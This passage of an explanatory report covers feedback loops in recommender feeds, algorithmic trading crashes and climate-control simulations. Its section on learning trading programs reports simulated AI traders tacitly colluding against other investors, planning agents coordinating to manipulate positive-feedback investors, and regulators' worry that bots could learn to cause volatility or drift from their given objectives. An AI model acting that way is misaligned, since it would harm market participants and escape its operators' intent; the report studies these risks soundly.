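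| Preferences used to judge the items | Maximises immediate engagement | Maximises long-term engagement | Long-term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender that maximised long-term engagement did best on the usual measure, but its users ended up with items they would originally have considered worthless. The one that maximised only immediate engagement shifted preferences in the same direction, but less. The penalty prevented most of this shift. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but it was 30%, which a commercial platform would be unlikely to accept voluntarily.

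Those results assume that the developer knows exactly how users' preferences change. When the researchers instead trained the recommenders on their inferred model of these changes, the penalty still helped greatly. But the model estimated the unpenalised recommender's combined score at 7.17, and the true score was 3.36. A developer relying on the model would have ranked the two recommenders correctly but badly underestimated the damage done by the unpenalised one.

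The researchers deliberately made the simulated users more predictable with some tastes than with others, so that changing users' preferences would improve the recommender's results. They acknowledge that real users may not be like this, and that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence recommenders have in practice.

### The Facebook and Instagram experiments

The largest field experiments took place during the 2020 US election. Academics worked with Meta to alter the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users from 24 September to 23 December. The main outcome was affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other. The researchers reported effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

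Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. People spent substantially less time on the platforms. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that, on Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds and exposure to uncivil posts fell by almost half. Polarisation did not change significantly. Another experiment removed reshared posts, which reduced political news in people's feeds but also had no detectable effect on polarisation.

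In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the echo chamber idea more directly with 23,377 users. They lowered the ranking of posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's politics, which cut the share of such posts in users' feeds from 53.7% to 36.2%. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on any of them.

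People who saw fewer like-minded posts were more likely to click on, like or share the ones that remained, which suggests that the new feed hadn't changed what they wanted. A system trained on these rates could interpret the increase as greater interest and put the posts back.

Nyhan and colleagues also measured what American adults on Facebook normally see. For the typical user, about half of the content came from like-minded sources and 15% from sources with opposing political views. Only about a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their feed from like-minded sources, and posts about politics made up 7% of the typical feed. Even a big change in ranking therefore changed only a small part of people's political information.

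Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, disputed what the chronological feed experiment showed about misinformation. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranked feed, partly to make untrustworthy news less visible, and Guess and colleagues did not report them. The experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that Meta had altered partly to limit untrustworthy news. Using a separate dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy news fell by about 24% during this period.

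Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop, and the two measures are comparable, the usual ranked feed would have had only about 22% less. Both assumptions are uncertain, because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the emergency measures only partly overlapped with the experiment. The criticism is still a good reason not to treat the result as a description of Facebook's normal ranking. It matters less for the finding on polarisation, although Bagchi and colleagues suggest that the changes might have affected other results too.

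### Turning X's feed on and off

All three Meta experiments took something away from people who had used a ranked feed for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both introducing and removing a ranked feed, without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to its ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the experiment.

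Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (SD) and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Turning the ranking off for people who were used to it had no significant effect on their views. Neither change altered affective polarisation or which party people supported.

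The difference probably arose because the ranked feed changed whom people followed. It showed more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations, and people who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Going back to a chronological feed does not undo this, because people still follow the accounts they added, and those follows are an input to the recommender.

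This is the best field evidence so far for a lasting effect on the loop. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, which could explain part of the asymmetry. The effect on opinions also came mainly from Republicans and independents, and it reflects one platform's ranking in one summer.

The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes a 2024 experiment in which Piccardi and colleagues reranked posts themselves. They moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in the feeds of 1,256 American X users in real time. Over ten days, this changed how users felt about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. This experiment targeted hostile content, while the Meta experiments changed the order of posts or the mix of sources, which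 may explain why only this one affected polarisation.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 social media users recruited from July to October 2024. Four aimed to reduce polarisation and the fifth to increase knowledge of the news. The experiment found significant effects on polarisation, users' positive experiences and the time they spent on the platform. The paper's title describes the result as less polarisation without sacrificing engagement.

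Milli and colleagues (2025) examined whether Twitter's engagement ranking gave people what they wanted. Compared with a chronological feed, it amplified angry posts attacking the other political side, and readers said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users didn't prefer the political posts it selected, which suggests that clicks are a poor guide to what people want even before any feedback loop begins. The audit measured immediate reactions, not lasting changes in opinion.

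Short experiments with YouTube recommendations have found little effect on opinions. Liu and colleagues (2025) steered people toward one-sided or balanced videos on a site built to resemble YouTube. The steering changed what people watched but had limited effects on their views about policy.

### What a short experiment can miss

These experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals. Iyer notes that people with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose feeds were ranked. If the ranking had influenced those friends, some of that influence still reached the people with chronological feeds.

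A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let $d$ be the average change in an opinion when only one person's feed changes, and suppose each person also adopts a fraction $g$ of the average change among the people around them. If the platform changes everyone's feed, the average change $y$ satisfies

$$y = d + g\,y, \qquad\text{so}\qquad y = \frac{d}{1-g}.$$

An experiment on scattered individuals measures $d$ but gives no information about $g$, a problem statisticians call interference. The full effect is twice $d$ if $g$ is 0.5 and ten times $d$ if $g$ is 0.9.

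Rankings can also affect users more slowly, by changing what creators post. Someone who posts for a million followers will not change style because a few thousand of them have a different feed. The treated and untreated groups therefore see posts by the same creators, and any effect the ranking has already had on those creators cancels out when researchers compare the groups. Creators may also take months or years to learn what a ranking rewards, while the experiments lasted from days to about three months.

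The Meta experiments ruled out effects on affective polarisation larger than about 0.03 SD, but participants had been treated for only six weeks, on average, when they were surveyed. The blogger tecunningham (2023) suggests that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times as large as what the experiments measured, after allowing for longer exposure, effects through friends and family, and the limited change in each feed. At the upper end, that would allow an effect of 0.6 SD, over half of the 1.1 SD rise in affective polarisation in the United States between 1978 and 2020.

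But 0.6 SD is the experiments' margin of error multiplied by a rough guess. The estimated effects were too small to distinguish from zero, and in the model above, if $d$ is zero, $y$ is zero for any value of $g$. Claiming a large hidden effect requires separate evidence, and tecunningham thinks the other evidence suggests there isn't one. American polarisation was already rising 20 years before social media existed. From 1996 to 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet, and many other countries with social media have seen no similar rise. On this view, social media probably contributed to the rise but didn't cause most of it.

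### Consumption, opinions and creators

The evidence is strongest for effects on what people consume. Changing the ranking changed what people saw in all the field experiments, and on X it also changed whom they followed. It is less clear whether years of recommendations narrow people's tastes. Jiang and colleagues cite an analysis of MovieLens in which the films recommended to users and the films they engaged with both became less varied over time. That fits the narrowing in the simulations, but people might also settle into favourite genres without a recommender. Jiang and colleagues also cite a Facebook study in which users' own choices limited the political variety of what they read more than the ranking did.

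The evidence supports modest effects of ranking on opinions within weeks, at least on views about current events and feelings toward the other party. It does not support the claim that ranking has changed many people's party or caused most of America's polarisation. It also does not establish that interests run away as they do in the simulations, since none of these experiments followed the same people through repeated rounds of recommendation and retraining to see whether small changes accumulated.

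Creators are the least understood part of the loop, but they can influence their audiences. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US election campaign, used quizzes with rewards to get young adults to follow progressive-minded video creators. The participants' policy views moved to the left. Together with the X experiment, this result makes it plausible that a ranking can shift opinions by changing whom people follow.

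Rankings may also change what creators make. Chaney and colleagues argue that they do, since companies such as Netflix and Amazon use data on their customers' behaviour to decide what to produce, but their simulation does not include this step. According to internal Facebook documents published by the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021, European political parties told the company that they had shifted to more negative posts after it changed its ranking in 2018 to favour comments and reshares. This testimony is more direct, but parties have an interest in blaming the platform for their own tone, so it is weak evidence about how large the effect was. A proper test would have to change the ranking for a creator's whole audience and last long enough for the creator to notice and adapt.

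## Algorithmic trading and market crashes

A recommender may take months to change what its users want, whereas a trading loop can run many times in a minute. A trading program reads a price and sends an order, which moves the price that other programs read next. If a falling price makes programs sell, their sales push it down further. This happened in the American stock market on 6 May 2010 and in cryptocurrency markets in October 2025. Programs following fixed rules did much of the selling in both crashes. The evidence on trading programs that learn comes mainly from simulations.

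### How a fall in price feeds on itself

Suppose a fund holds assets worth 100, bought with 80 of borrowed money and 20 of its own, which is its equity. Its leverage, meaning assets divided by equity, is 5, and under its rules it must keep it there. If prices fall by 1%, the assets are worth 99 and the equity 19, because the debt hasn't changed. Leverage has risen to about 5.2. To bring it back to 5, the fund must sell assets worth 4 and repay debt with the money, leaving it with assets worth 95.

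If each unit sold lowers the price by 0.2%, selling 4 lowers it by another 0.8%. That forces a further sale about 0.8 times as large, and so on. With $\lambda$ for the size of each round relative to the one before, the total fall is

$$1\%\times(1+\lambda+\lambda^2+\dots)=\frac{1\%}{1-\lambda},$$

which is 5% when $\lambda$ is 0.8. If each unit sold lowers the price by 0.3%, $\lambda$ is 1.2 and every round is bigger than the last.

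This sum assumes the fund's holdings stay constant. The table compares it with a calculation in which they shrink as the fund sells.

| Round | Fall at 0.2% per unit, constant size | Fall at 0.2%, shrinking fund | Fall at 0.3% per unit, constant size | Fall at 0.3%, shrinking fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial shock | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 1 | 0.80% | 0.80% | 1.20% | 1.20% |
| 2 | 0.64% | 0.61% | 1.44% | 1.37% |
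| 3 | 0.51% | 0.44% | 1.73% | 1.47% |
| 4 | 0.41% | 0.31% | 2.07% | 1.46% |
| Total over all rounds | 5% | about 3.8% | no limit | about 12% |

Even the unstable cascade eventually stops, because a smaller fund has less to sell after each fall. Once the fund's assets drop below about 83, each round of selling is smaller than the last, and the fund still holds more than half of its original assets when the selling ends.

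Here $\lambda$ is the loop's gain, the amount that must be sold after a 1% fall multiplied by the effect of each unit sold on the price. A fund with leverage of 3 would sell only 2 after a 1% fall, which halves $\lambda$ to 0.4 and limits the total fall to about 1.7%. The price effect of a sale is harder to control because it grows when buyers withdraw, as they often do in a crash. A stable loop can therefore become unstable within hours, even if nobody changes the rules.

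Investors can end up selling together even if they haven't borrowed. Kohli (2026) notes in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* that before the crash of October 1987, investors had $60–90 billion of shares under "portfolio insurance", a set of formulas that called for selling as prices fell. In August 2007, funds that picked shares by computer found that they held similar positions and were all selling them at once. Up to $2 trillion is now under some form of volatility management, which can require selling when prices become more erratic.

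### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The staffs of the two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, that September. It begins at 2:32 p.m. New York time, on a day when prices were already volatile and buyers scarce. To protect the shares it held against a fall in price, a large mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are electronically traded futures on the S&P 500 share index.

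The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High volume usually means there are many buyers, but volume also rises when fast trading firms pass the same contracts back and forth. According to the official account, such firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in one 14-second period but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Gary Gensler, then chairman of the CFTC, called this "hot potato volume" in remarks quoted in Euromoney's *Securities trading*. To sell its contracts, the fund needed buyers willing to hold them for longer than a few seconds.

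The volume rule could therefore create its own feedback loop. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to $m$ contracts of trading in the next minute, counting every time it changes hands. The program then sells $0.09m$ more contracts. If $m$ is 5, it sells about 65% faster than if each contract changed hands only once. If $m$ is above 11, its sales keep growing even without any other trading. These values of $m$ are illustrative, but Kyle (2014), in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, also argues that hot-potato trading sped up the program's selling.

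By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the price of the E-mini had dropped by more than 5% in under five minutes. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained on the exchange, less than 1% of the morning's level. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise, even though the program blamed for the drop kept selling until about 2:51. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its price before the drop.

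The disruption had meanwhile spread to individual shares and to funds that trade like shares. Many private investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a chosen level, but there were now almost no buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled those trades.

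### The dispute over causes

The official account didn't name the seller, but CNNMoney (2010) reported that it was widely believed to be Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. The company had said in May that it was one of perhaps 250 firms trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, also told Congress in May that its markets had functioned properly and it hadn't needed to cancel any trades.

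Most of the argument about the crash concerns high-frequency traders. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) uses exchange records that identify the account behind every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before. Of more than 15,000 accounts, it classifies 16 as high-frequency traders, which bought and sold constantly but held little at any time. These accounts made up 34% of normal trading volume, yet together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Slower market makers never held more than about 1,500. In the minutes before the low, long-term sellers sold roughly 30,000 contracts more than long-term buyers bought, and both groups of intermediaries were far too small to absorb the difference. Most of it went to traders who could sell the equivalent shares at the same time, which carried the selling pressure into the stock market.

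It is less clear whether the fast firms made the fall worse. In a 2011 draft, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues concluded that these firms hadn't triggered the crash but that their response to the selling had made prices more volatile. The published version avoids causal conclusions because prices and holdings influence each other. It reports that the relationship between the fast firms' holdings and the price didn't change significantly during the fall, but also that shortly before the pause these firms quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, while the price dropped further.

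The two versions conflict less than they seem to. Fast firms normally sell just before a price drops, taking the last buy orders at the old price. On the three ordinary days, they accounted for 55% of this last-moment selling, compared with 34% of all selling into existing buy orders. A firm that does the same in a crash is behaving as usual, but its sales matter more because hardly any buyers remain. With room for only 4,000 contracts, these firms could not have been expected to prevent the crash, and Kyle argues that they were too small either to cause it or to stop it.

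Other researchers dispute the importance of the large order. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the seller only placed orders and waited for buyers, and never accepted a lower price to sell at once. But Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half of the order consisted of market orders, which accept the best available price. They suggest that the usual trading link between the futures and the matching share fund may have broken down. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader based near London, with placing large E-mini sell orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and "spoofing", the legal name for this practice. Economists still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

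The large order was probably an important trigger, since it was the biggest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year. But if the price rose while the program was still selling, the order can't be the whole explanation, and the number of buyers must also have changed.

### Automatic liquidation in October 2025

The main instrument in the cryptocurrency crash was the perpetual future, a contract that follows the price of a coin and never expires. A trader puts down a deposit, called margin, instead of the full value. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) reports that centralised exchanges handled about $58.5 trillion of these contracts in 2024, more than three times their trade in the coins themselves. In an example from *Autodeleveraging* (2025), a trader puts down $1,000 on a $10,000 position, and a 10% fall in the price uses up the entire deposit. To avoid a loss of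 its own, the exchange automatically closes the position before that point. Closing it means selling, so this safety rule can push the price down to the level at which the exchange must close the next trader's position.

On Friday 10 October, Donald Trump announced a 100% tariff on Chinese imports. Bitcoin fell more than 14% from its high that day, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*, and a smaller coin, ATOM, briefly dropped from $4 to a tenth of a cent on the exchange Binance. CoinShares estimates that exchanges closed $19 billion of traders' positions. The data company Amberdata counted $9.9 billion, 70% of it within 40 minutes. These totals depend on which exchanges a company covers, and they measure the size of the positions, so the traders' losses were smaller. SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds*, published by a law firm, reports that at least 1.6 million accounts were affected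 and that people still disagree about whether the main cause was leverage, an attack or a failure of the exchanges' systems.

FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* explains why the selling spread from coin to coin. Many traders used one pool of margin for all their positions. When a weak coin fell, the pool shrank, and the exchange could then close positions in other coins that had no problems of their own. Frozen screens also kept some traders from adding money in time. FTI calls the result a liquidation spiral.

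A measurement from one exchange suggests that the spiral was weaker than that description implies. Hyperliquid publishes every trade, so *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) could estimate $\lambda$ during the crash, using the same two factors as in the fund example. The estimate was roughly 0.1 to 0.2, far below 1, which means forced sales added only 11 to 25% to the initial selling. The crash was still violent because the shock was large, many leveraged positions faced liquidation just below the starting price, and buyers withdrew. About 88% of the forced selling occurred in the first half hour.

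The exchange's rules helped keep $\lambda$ low, because its backstop absorbed 63% of the forced selling without sending it to the open market. An exchange can do this through auto-deleveraging, which closes a losing position against a winning one on the opposite side, so no sale affects the market price. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) estimates that Hyperliquid closed about $2.05 billion of positions this way on 10 October, across 75 coins.

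This stability comes at the winning trader's expense. Someone who owned bitcoin and had bet on a fall as protection could lose that protection in the middle of the crash, and might then sell the bitcoin. If the sale took place on another exchange, Garcia Seuma's estimate wouldn't include it. Nobody has made the same measurement for the market as a whole, so exchanges may have amplified one another's falls even though the loop on Hyperliquid was damped.

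Jenna Wright, an executive at the trading company LMAX Group, takes the most favourable view. In *October's crash shows crypto has come of age*, Wright calls the episode a stress test that the market broadly passed, unlike the failures of 2022. An industry executive has an interest in saying so, but the forced selling did stop within hours.

### Trading programs that learn

The programs in both crashes followed selling rules that people had written, but a program that learns can develop a selling rule that its developers did not write or want.

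*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin for the European Central Bank, describes experiments with simulated investors in a mutual fund. Each investor could stay in the fund or redeem (take their money out). Whether the fund survived depended on how many left, as in a bank run, unless it was sound enough to survive everyone leaving or bad enough to fail even if everyone stayed. Some investors learned by trial and error, using Q-learning, while others were language models that reasoned about a written description of the situation.

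The Q-learning investors all redeemed, even from funds strong enough to survive a complete withdrawal. The researchers attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Suppose staying pays 1.10 with a probability of 95% and nothing otherwise, while redeeming always pays 1.00. Staying is the better choice because it pays 1.045 on average. But if the program moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward each new result, a single failure lowers its estimate for staying from 1.045 to 0.94. The program then switches to redeeming, and it gets no new evidence about staying until it tries staying again.

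The language models never redeemed when the fund was strong. But in the middle range, identical models with identical instructions made different predictions about what the others would do, and the share that redeemed was hard to predict. Economic theory allows two outcomes in that range, everyone staying or everyone leaving, and the instructions gave no reason to expect one over the other. When each model received its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, the models' beliefs converged and they acted alike. The same information had no effect on the Q-learning investors.

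The experiments are highly simplified, and a bank's trading system would consider more than one fund and two possible actions. The experiments still show that a regulator can't predict a market's stability from the investors' goals alone, since both groups had the same goals. They also complicate the worry about similar models, because the investors running the same language model did not all act alike.

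Learning programs can also coordinate to their own benefit. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated traders that used Q-learning and had private information about an asset. Without communicating, the traders learned to hold back from using that information, and so earned more at the expense of everyone else. Competing traders should exploit such information quickly, which moves the price toward the asset's true value. In some markets, the programs sustained this restraint by responding to price moves that suggested a rival had traded too aggressively. In noisier markets, a program that lost money on an aggressive trade through bad luck avoided such trades from then on, and when all the programs made this mistake, they all profited. Laws against collusion usually depend on finding an agreement, which these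 programs never made.

Dou and Goldstein have since studied AI traders that plan. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports their finding that informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate "positive-feedback" investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. A trader can exploit these investors by buying first, waiting while their purchases push the price higher, and then selling to them. This is a form of steering, because the trader profits from a price movement it helped to create. The finding isn't evidence that AI traders already do this. Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns* describes a broader concern from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which suggested in a 2025 report that trading bots might learn that volatility is profitable and act to cause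 it.

### Many firms, similar models

Jonathan Hall, a former trader and a member of the same committee, argued in the speech *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) that trading programs might become more alike. Investors move their money to whichever model performs best, Hall said, and once firms agree on the best design, nobody has a financial reason to fund a different one. Human traders differ partly because each can take in only a little of the available information, and programs that read everything might lose that variety. Hall also pointed out that tiny changes in an image can make a neural network confidently misclassify it, and wondered whether a tiny change in prices could turn a "buy" signal into a "strong sell". Hall acknowledged that convergence is not certain. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading* notes that AI could also reduce herding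 if it gave firms better risk management and more personalised strategies.

Kohli tested the effect of similarity with a simulation of AI agents that manage private investors' savings. Each agent forms a view of the market, chooses investments, checks the risk and trades. The views depend partly on a foundation model, the large general-purpose model on which a company builds its product, and only a few companies supply these. The number of independent opinions among any large number of clients approaches

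$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{(1-h)\,\bigl[\rho+(1-\rho)H\bigr]} .$$

$H$ measures market concentration as the sum of the providers' squared market shares. $\rho$ is how far different providers' models vary together, and $h$ is the part of each view that depends on the individual client. One provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, which gives an $H$ of 0.66. With $\rho$ at 0.48 and $h$ at 0.4, millions of clients act like about two independent investors. Splitting the market equally among very many providers would raise that number only to 3.5.

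In the simulation, the large falls came from automated risk rules rather than from this lack of variety. Some agents cut their holdings when volatility rose, and others halved them after a loss of 15%. Agents also traded more after big market moves, because clients then opened their apps. Shared opinions mostly moved money from one share to another, so they crowded clients into the same companies but didn't cause them to leave the market together.

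To isolate the effect of this automation, Kohli gave the same opinions to a traditional automated adviser that reviews each client only every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. The worst five-day falls caused by the AI agents were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by the traditional adviser, and they grew by nearly 40% each time the agents' share of the market doubled. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents holding 10% of the market would have deepened the fall by about 8.6 percentage points.

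In combination, giving agents different thresholds, spreading their trades over several days and limiting their share of trading reduced the worst falls by 63%, with no measurable cost to clients. Using more providers made no difference.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), by contrast, treats a shared model as a common weakness and argues that only different models, separated markets or hard limits on the agents' orders can prevent a simultaneous sell-off. It differs from Kohli partly because Kohli's simulation used the same risk rules whichever company supplied the model, so changing the supplier couldn't make agents sell at different times. If the foundation model decided when to sell, concentration might matter a great deal. In Ezaki and colleagues' road game, for example, nearly all the agents on one GPT model switched roads on the same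 morning. Kohli also finds that concentration multiplies the damage if someone compromises a major provider.

Kohli's simulation uses equations rather than a language model to represent the agents' opinions, and the 10% share is also an assumption. Surveys show that many investors ask AI for advice, but far fewer let it trade for them without approval. The result is best read as a warning that, if automated advice spreads, the rules for when each account sells may matter more than the model behind the advice.

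### What the Bank of England has said

In October 2025, Hall told a committee of British MPs that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, but that herding could become a danger and the Bank would keep watching (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The MPs later accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. In April 2026, the Bank rejected the accusation and said it was already running simulations focused on herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

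By June the Bank of England's tone was more urgent. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, said that AI agents could amplify volatility if they responded in similar ways to the same triggers, especially if their objectives drifted from the ones they were given. She said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports a stronger warning from Hall in November that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, which is the ability to trade without moving the price much.

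The October 2025 statement described current use, while the later ones described what might follow if firms gave agents more freedom, so they don't contradict each other. Hall had already warned of correlated and brittle trading agents in 2024, but stressed that nothing of the kind was visible in the market. By 2026, officials had changed their view of how soon it might happen. Breeden said the pace of AI progress had surprised the Bank that spring, and that the Bank should expect more surprises.

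### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops or limits trading when prices move too far too fast. The safeguard that paused the E-mini triggers if a chain of automatic orders would push the price more than six index points, about half a percent at the time, beyond its last level. During the pause, traders can place, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. An auction then sets a new opening price. The United States also has a market-wide breaker, which halts share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 has fallen by 7% in a day and again at 13%, and closes the market at 20%.

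Pausing trading can steady a market because the price can't fall any further in that market during the pause, so no new fall sets off automatic sales. The pause also gives buyers who were too slow or too nervous to act time to return. In the fund example, enough of them could reduce the effect of each unit sold from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the cascade would fade instead of growing. A pause differs from the delay in the worked example at the start, where the controller overshot because the error kept changing while it waited.

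The events of May 2010 fit this explanation well. The E-mini stopped falling almost as soon as the five-second pause ended, even though the large seller kept selling. This is the best single piece of evidence that a short halt can break a selling loop. But it is only one case, and buyers might have returned without the halt. Researchers can rarely run anything close to a controlled test, because exchanges halt trading only when something is already going wrong.

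Longer halts have a mixed record. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the US market-wide circuit breaker halted trading on four days. On 16 March the S&P 500 closed about 12% down, well below the level at which trading had stopped that morning. This doesn't mean the halt failed, because a halt can only interrupt selling that feeds on itself, and investors also had good reason to think that companies were worth less.

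A breaker can also encourage selling. Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before trading stops, which economists call the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. The breaker closed the market twice in its first four days, the second time within half an hour of the opening, and regulators then withdrew it. Chinese shares were already falling, so the breaker may not have been the main cause of the selling, but the speed of the second closure is consistent with the magnet effect.

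Halting trading in one part of a connected market can shift the problem to another part. In 2010 the pause in futures trading protected the futures market, but thousands of share trades were still going through at absurd prices. Regulators responded by adding price limits for individual securities. On 24 August 2015 these limits caused nearly 1,300 trading halts in 471 funds and shares, which made it hard for traders to value many of the funds. Cryptocurrency has no market-wide circuit breaker. If a single exchange stopped trading, it would also stop closing its customers' positions, and their losses might exceed their deposits by the time it reopened.

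For AI agents, officials and researchers mostly propose variations on the same tools. Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a meltdown. Hall wanted each trading program to have a kill switch, internal loss limits and human oversight, though oversight is difficult at this speed. Loss limits protect a firm by making it sell after a fall, so if many firms set them at similar levels, they recreate the loop that the circuit breaker is supposed to stop. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* proposes limiting the combined orders of all agents before any trade takes place. Someone would have to see every firm's orders to enforce this limit, although Kohli describes a way to compute the total without revealing individual clients' data.

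A limit on combined orders could also curb selling that is too gradual to trigger a trading halt. Kohli's simulated market already has the 7% circuit breaker, but the agents still deepen its worst falls because they can sell over several days without triggering it.

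## Climate control and indirect effects on the environment

A feedback loop that controlled the planet's temperature would run about once a year, far more slowly than one in a financial market. Such loops exist only in computer simulations, where most of them adjust stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposed way to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles, or gases that form them, high into the atmosphere. AI affects the environment through loops that nobody designed to control the climate. Self-driving cars encourage more travel by making it easier, satellite alerts change where people clear forest, and forecasts of data centres' electricity demand influence which power stations companies build.

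### A controller for the stratosphere

The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it formed droplets that scatter sunlight, and the Earth's surface cooled by about 0.5 °C. *The Engineering of Climate Engineering* (MacMartin and Kravitz, 2019) reviews what it would take to do this deliberately. Reflecting another 1% of sunlight would more than offset the warming effect of all the carbon dioxide people have emitted so far. But it would do little to stop carbon dioxide from acidifying the oceans, and it would not restore the old pattern of rainfall.

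The operators would have to decide where to inject as well as how much. High-altitude winds carry aerosols toward the poles, and most stay in the hemisphere where they were injected. Cooling one hemisphere more than the other shifts tropical rainfall, while injecting only at the equator cools the tropics too much compared with the poles. The most advanced simulations therefore control three temperature measures: the global average, the difference between the hemispheres, and the difference between the equator and the poles. They inject sulphur dioxide at 15 and 30 degrees north and south. Equal injections at the two 15-degree sites produce a fairly even aerosol layer, injecting more at the northern sites cools the north more, and using the 30-degree sites cools the high latitudes more.

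After each simulated year, a controller compares the three measures with their targets and sets the next injections. For each measure it calculates

$$u_k = \hat u_k + K_P\,e_k + K_I\sum_{j=0}^{k} e_j ,$$

where $u_k$ is the amount of sunlight to reflect and $e_k$ is the gap between the measured temperature and the target in year $k$. The first term, $\hat u_k$, is the amount that a climate model predicted in advance. The second responds to the latest gap and the third to the sum of all gaps so far, which is why engineers call the method proportional-integral control. $K_P$ and $K_I$ are the gains.

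The controller uses the sum of past gaps because responding only to the latest gap would never fully close it. MacMartin, Kravitz and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamics of the coupled human-climate system resulting from closed-loop control*, fitted a simple model of the ocean and atmosphere to a full climate model. In the simple model, extra heating of 2.4 watts per square metre eventually warms the Earth by 2 °C. With the stronger of their two proportional gains and no sum, the warming would settle at about 0.8 °C, because the controller reflects sunlight only while there is a gap. Including the sum makes the correction grow every year until the gap disappears.

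This controller uses fixed gains that engineers choose beforehand, much like cruise control in a car, so it isn't AI. In 20 simulations running to the end of the century, it held all three measures close to their targets while carbon dioxide kept rising. Regional temperature and rainfall still changed, though by less than they would have without injection. MacMartin and Kravitz are sure that operators could control at least three features of the climate and fairly sure that they couldn't control as many as 100, but nobody knows the limit.

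### Controlling a system nobody fully understands

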